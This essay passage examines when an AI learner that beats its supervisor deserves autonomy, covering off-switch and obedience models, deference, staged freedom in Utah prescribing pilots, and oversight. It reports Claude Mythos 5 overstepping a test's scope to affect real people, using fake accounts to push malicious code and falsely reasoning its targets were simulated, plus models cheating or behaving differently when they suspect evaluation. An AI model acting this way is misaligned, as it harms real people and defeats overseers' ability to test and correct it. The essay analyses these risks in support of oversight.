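Testing against real outcomes is slow. A learner that leads its supervisor by six points and disagrees with it on 12% of questions needs about 260 scored questions for a reliable test. A committee that makes five comparable decisions a month would take more than four years to collect that many, even if each outcome were known immediately. By then its members would probably be considering a different model. Questions that resolve within weeks give faster results, but skill at predicting next month's events may not carry over to predicting the next decade's.

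For some decisions, nobody can observe the outcome needed to check them. Fluri and colleagues point out that nobody can find out whether a jailed suspect would have committed another crime if released. Suppose a judge decides on bail and a learner disagrees in 100 cases. In 50 of them, the judge released someone the learner would have jailed, and the outcomes show that the learner was right 40 times and wrong 10 times, a net lead of 30. In the other 50, the judge jailed someone the learner would have released, so there are no outcomes to check, and the learner could be right in all of those cases or wrong in all of them. Overall, the learner could be anywhere from 20 cases behind the judge to 80 ahead, so nobody can tell whether it is better. Letting the learner decide a random share of the cases would supply the missing outcomes, but someone would have to act on its judgment before knowing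 whether it was better.

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If a learner warns of a power shortage and the grid operator buys extra capacity in time, the shortage never happens, and the tester counts a useful warning as a mistake.

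## What outperformance says about trust

Even when a learner clearly outperforms its supervisor, someone still has to decide how much it should do unsupervised. That decision depends on three separate claims:

- The learner scores higher than its supervisor on a test.
- It will also do better on the new cases it meets in use.
- It pursues what its supervisor wants.

The first claim can be true when the other two are false. Suppose a hospital trains a learner to predict which emergency patients will come back within a week, and sends home those the learner predicts will not. Doctors make this prediction with 80% accuracy and the learner with 86%. The learner does better because it has learned that patients who live far away rarely come back, since they go to a hospital nearer home. The higher accuracy is real, but it would disappear in a remote region with only one hospital, where this pattern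 doesn't hold. Even at the original hospital, relying on the learner means sending home sick people who then need treatment elsewhere, which the doctors never wanted.

Tests on new sources and new domains provide evidence for the second claim. The third is harder to test because a learner that optimizes for a high score behaves just like one that optimizes for what its supervisor wants, as long as the score captures the supervisor's wishes.

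A recent incident shows that a skilled model can still behave badly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

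*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it could recognise, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

### When a machine gains by letting a person stop it

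A capable machine might accept being stopped if this served its own aim. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a machine that aims to benefit a person but is unsure what would benefit them. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to stop it.

Suppose the machine estimates that an action has a 70% chance of leaving the person 10 units better off and a 30% chance of leaving them 20 units worse off.

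| The machine's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a person who always judges correctly | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Wait for a person who judges wrongly 10% of the time | 9 | −2 | 5.7 |

Waiting is best because the person's decision gives the machine information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

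The result weakens as the machine becomes more confident or the person less reliable. Let $p$ be the machine's probability that the action is good, $G$ the gain if it is, $L$ the loss if it is not, and $e$ the person's error rate. If acting at once looks better than switching off, waiting is better still only when

$$e < \frac{(1-p)L}{pG+(1-p)L}.$$

With the numbers in the table, the person can be wrong up to 46% of the time. If the machine assigns a 98% probability to the action being good, the limit falls to 3.9%, and at 100% the person must never be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

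A learner that outperforms its supervisor therefore tends to have less reason to wait, because it has better grounds for confidence and its supervisor makes more mistakes than it does. Waiting less is reasonable if the learner's confidence is accurate. But a learner might be 98% sure of actions that are good only 70% of the time, while its supervisor is wrong 10% of the time. It then acts because it expects 9.4 from acting and 8.8 from waiting, when acting really averages 1 and waiting averages 5.7.

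Testers can partly check for this overconfidence by counting how often the learner is right when it reports 98% confidence. Making the learner as unsure as possible would not solve the problem, because it would then be of little use. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a machine was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and added uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

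*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the machine may hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. The argument still assumes that the machine's aim is to benefit the person, which is most of the third claim. A machine with some other aim has no reason to value the person's judgment of what is good for them. In the original game, the off switch is also the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the machine had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

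### When a machine should disobey

People sometimes give orders that do not serve their own wishes. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a machine that receives an order at every step, uses the orders to infer what the person wants, and then does what seems best for them. They measure its advantage over an obedient machine as

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{reward of the machine's action} - \text{reward of the order}\big].$$

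As in the disagreement identity, the machine can gain only when it disobeys. Milli and colleagues prove that a machine that has a correct model of the person and makes the best use of past orders never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better unless the person's orders are always optimal. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the machine can eventually gain, but the longer it takes to learn what they want.

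The result can reverse if the machine's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a travel assistant judges flights only by price and duration. Three flights cost £100, £200 and £300 and take two, three and four hours. However the assistant weighs price against duration, the middle flight is never the single best choice. If a traveller orders it because it is the only one with wheelchair access, the assistant will treat the order as a mistake and book another.

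In Milli and colleagues' simulations, machines that ignored relevant features could do worse than obedient ones. Machines that considered both relevant and irrelevant features still outperformed obedient ones, and they obeyed more often than machines with the correct model. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a check in which the machine obeys every order for an initial period and records how often an order fits no possible preference in its model, as with the middle flight. If this happens more than rarely, the model is probably missing something, so the machine keeps obeying. With an initial period of ten orders, a machine with this check did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

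The check can miss a gap in the model. If the only accessible flight had been the slowest and most expensive, the order would have fitted a taste for slow, expensive flights, and the assistant would not have noticed the gap. As with any attempt to infer goals from behaviour, a tester may not be able to tell a mistake from an unusual wish by looking at the orders alone. Measuring $\Delta$ therefore requires other evidence of what the person wanted, such as their answer when asked afterwards.

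### When a person should hand over the decision

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) count a person as deferring to an expert if, whatever the decision, that person would rather have it made with the expert's probabilities than with their own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney.

A simpler rule would be to adopt whatever probabilities the expert gives, but this fails if the expert is unsure whether it deserves deference. A person who assumes that it does is then certain of something the expert doubts, so they cannot share all of the expert's opinions. Dorst and colleagues prove that their own standard is equivalent to a weaker condition. For every quantity $X$ and every threshold $t$,

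$$\mathbb{E}\big[X \mid \text{the expert's estimate of } X \text{ is at least } t\big] \ge t,$$

where the expectation is the person's own. If they learn that the expert's estimate is high, theirs should be at least as high as the threshold.

Better average accuracy alone does not meet this standard. The following example adapts one of theirs to a doctor deciding whether a rash is eczema.

| True cause | Doctor's probability of this cause | Learner's probability of eczema if this is the cause |
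|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 40% | 90% |
| Psoriasis | 10% | 90% |
| Fungal infection | 50% | 40% |

The learner can rule out a fungal infection when there is none, but is then overconfident about eczema. Its expected squared error on whether the rash is eczema is 0.165, compared with 0.24 for the doctor, who always says 40%. Suppose a treatment has a benefit of 15 if the rash is eczema and does 85 of harm if it is not, so it is worth giving only when eczema is more than 85% likely. Using the learner's probabilities, the doctor would treat every patient for whom the learner puts the probability of eczema at 90%. Only 80% of these patients have eczema, so the treatment would do an average net harm of 5 per patient treated. The doctor should therefore not hand over this decision, although handing over would help for a treatment worth giving whenever eczema is more than 60% likely.

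To look for this fault, a tester can check whether at least 90% of the patients given a probability of 90% or more have eczema. Passing this check at a few thresholds does not show that the learner's probabilities are good enough for every decision. Dorst and colleagues prove that deferring to an expert on every decision requires expecting the expert to be more accurate than oneself by every reasonable measure, but most tests report only one measure.

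Few people need to hand over every decision. Dorst and colleagues point out that people trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. Tests of a learner can likewise support deferring to it on the kinds of questions they covered.

Their standard also combines the expert's probabilities with the person's own values. A doctor who uses a learner's probabilities to choose a treatment still decides which outcomes matter. If the learner chooses the treatment, its aims affect the result, and the doctor needs the third claim as well.

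### Freedom in stages

None of these arguments provides a test that would justify full freedom at once. A supervisor can instead give a learner a little freedom, check the results, and then extend it. Utah is trying this with an AI from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). For the next 400, physicians review the prescriptions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm from a mistake.

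If an AI makes no serious errors in 100 cases, its serious error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%, by the earlier formula for failures that random tests miss. With 500 cases, the limit falls to about 0.6%. The table shows the chance that an AI with a given serious error rate completes each number of cases without a serious error.

| True rate of serious errors | No errors in 100 cases | No errors in 500 cases |
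|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.6% | 55% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |

An AI that makes a serious error with one patient in 100 would therefore pass the first stage more than a third of the time. After that stage, physicians may discover errors only once patients have the prescription. If the true rate were 3%, the AI would make serious errors with about 12 of the next 400 patients, though prompt review would reveal the first after about 33 patients on average.

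It helps to decide in advance what happens if an error appears. One serious error in the first 100 cases would raise the plausible limit to about 4.7%. To bring it back to 3%, physicians would need to review about 160 cases in total without finding a second. The right limit depends on the possible harm. For a treatment where even one serious error in 10,000 would be too many, physicians would need to review about 30,000 cases without finding any.

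These limits assume that physicians notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limits double to about 6% and 1.2%. The calculation also assumes that later cases resemble earlier ones. A new version of the model, a wider list of drugs or different patients could change the error rate. It could also change if patients learn which answers get them the drug they want.

Weekly samples can detect such a change, but slowly. Suppose the AI treats 200 patients a week, physicians check 20 of them, and an update raises the rate of serious errors to 2%. The AI would then make about four serious errors a week, and the sample would have roughly a one in three chance of including at least one. On average, the physicians would first see one after about three weeks, when the AI had made about 12.

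An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Before the pilot had results, Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported company data showing that the AI matched doctors in more than 99% of cases. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

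The two agreement figures may not measure the same thing, and the pilot's sample was small. Neither figure is an error rate, because the physician may be the one who is wrong in a disagreement. The reviewers worked for the company, though the state has begun an independent review.

### Oversight of a more capable system

Some developers want their models to accept human oversight no matter how capable the models become. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to put safety first when aims conflict, meaning they should not undermine appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. It explains that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability and asks a model to fail at a task rather than work around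 the rules.

Human oversight can be worthwhile even if people are no better at the task than the model. Suppose oversight loses 1 unit of value if the model is trustworthy and saves 100 if it is not. Oversight is then worthwhile if the chance that the model is untrustworthy exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%. A higher test score does little to lower this chance, because it is mainly evidence of skill. It may even strengthen the case for oversight, since a more skilled model with flawed values could do more damage.

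Needless deference also has drawbacks. The learner from the first section answered 86% of questions correctly and its supervisor 80%. They disagreed on 12 of every 100 questions, and the learner was right on 9 of those. If the supervisor overrules it every time they disagree, accuracy falls back to 80%. Reviewing the disagreements improves on the learner alone only if the supervisor picks the right answer in more than three quarters of them. Waiting for review can also do harm. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz puts the avoidable medical costs of patients not taking their medication at more than $100 billion a year. Oskowitz has a commercial interest in the pilot, and missed renewals can account for only part of that sum, but patients who run out of medicine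 while waiting for a doctor are still worse off.

Much of this conflict disappears if the supervisor can stop the learner but doesn't have to approve every decision. Routine approval lowers accuracy whenever the supervisor's judgment is worse than the learner's. The power to stop the learner lowers accuracy much less if the supervisor uses it only when there are signs of serious harm, although someone still has to watch for those signs.

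### Models that suspect a test

All of this evidence is weaker if a model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in earlier AISI tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

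Suspicion of being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and some evidence suggests that it can. Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness in Mythos 5.2's internal activity and linked them to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

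peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect in one environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line to the prompt, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings tentative, since the work took only a couple of days. They do fit experiments that Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes, in which covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it.

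The same uncertainty applies to apparent progress. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the situation that led to the AISI incident. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

Reviewed cases could be much weaker evidence for staged freedom if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of 500 reviewed cases and makes no serious errors in any of them. Only 20 cases then show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. With no serious errors in 20 cases, a serious error rate of up to about 14% is still plausible, compared with 0.6% for all 500. This calculation is pessimistic because many models may behave the same either way, and a patient asking about acne looks less like a test than an alignment evaluation does.

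A model that thinks it is in a test may also behave worse, as Mythos 5 did when it reasoned that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in tests as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The model's stated reasons may be invalid, and it may reason the same way about real people.

Checking real work makes tests harder for a model to detect. If physicians choose each week's sample at random after the AI has prescribed, nothing about a case can reveal whether they will review it. The model may still behave well because such checks take place, which protects patients for as long as the checks continue. A good record under these conditions is a reason to keep sampling, but only weak evidence of how the model would behave if the sampling stopped.
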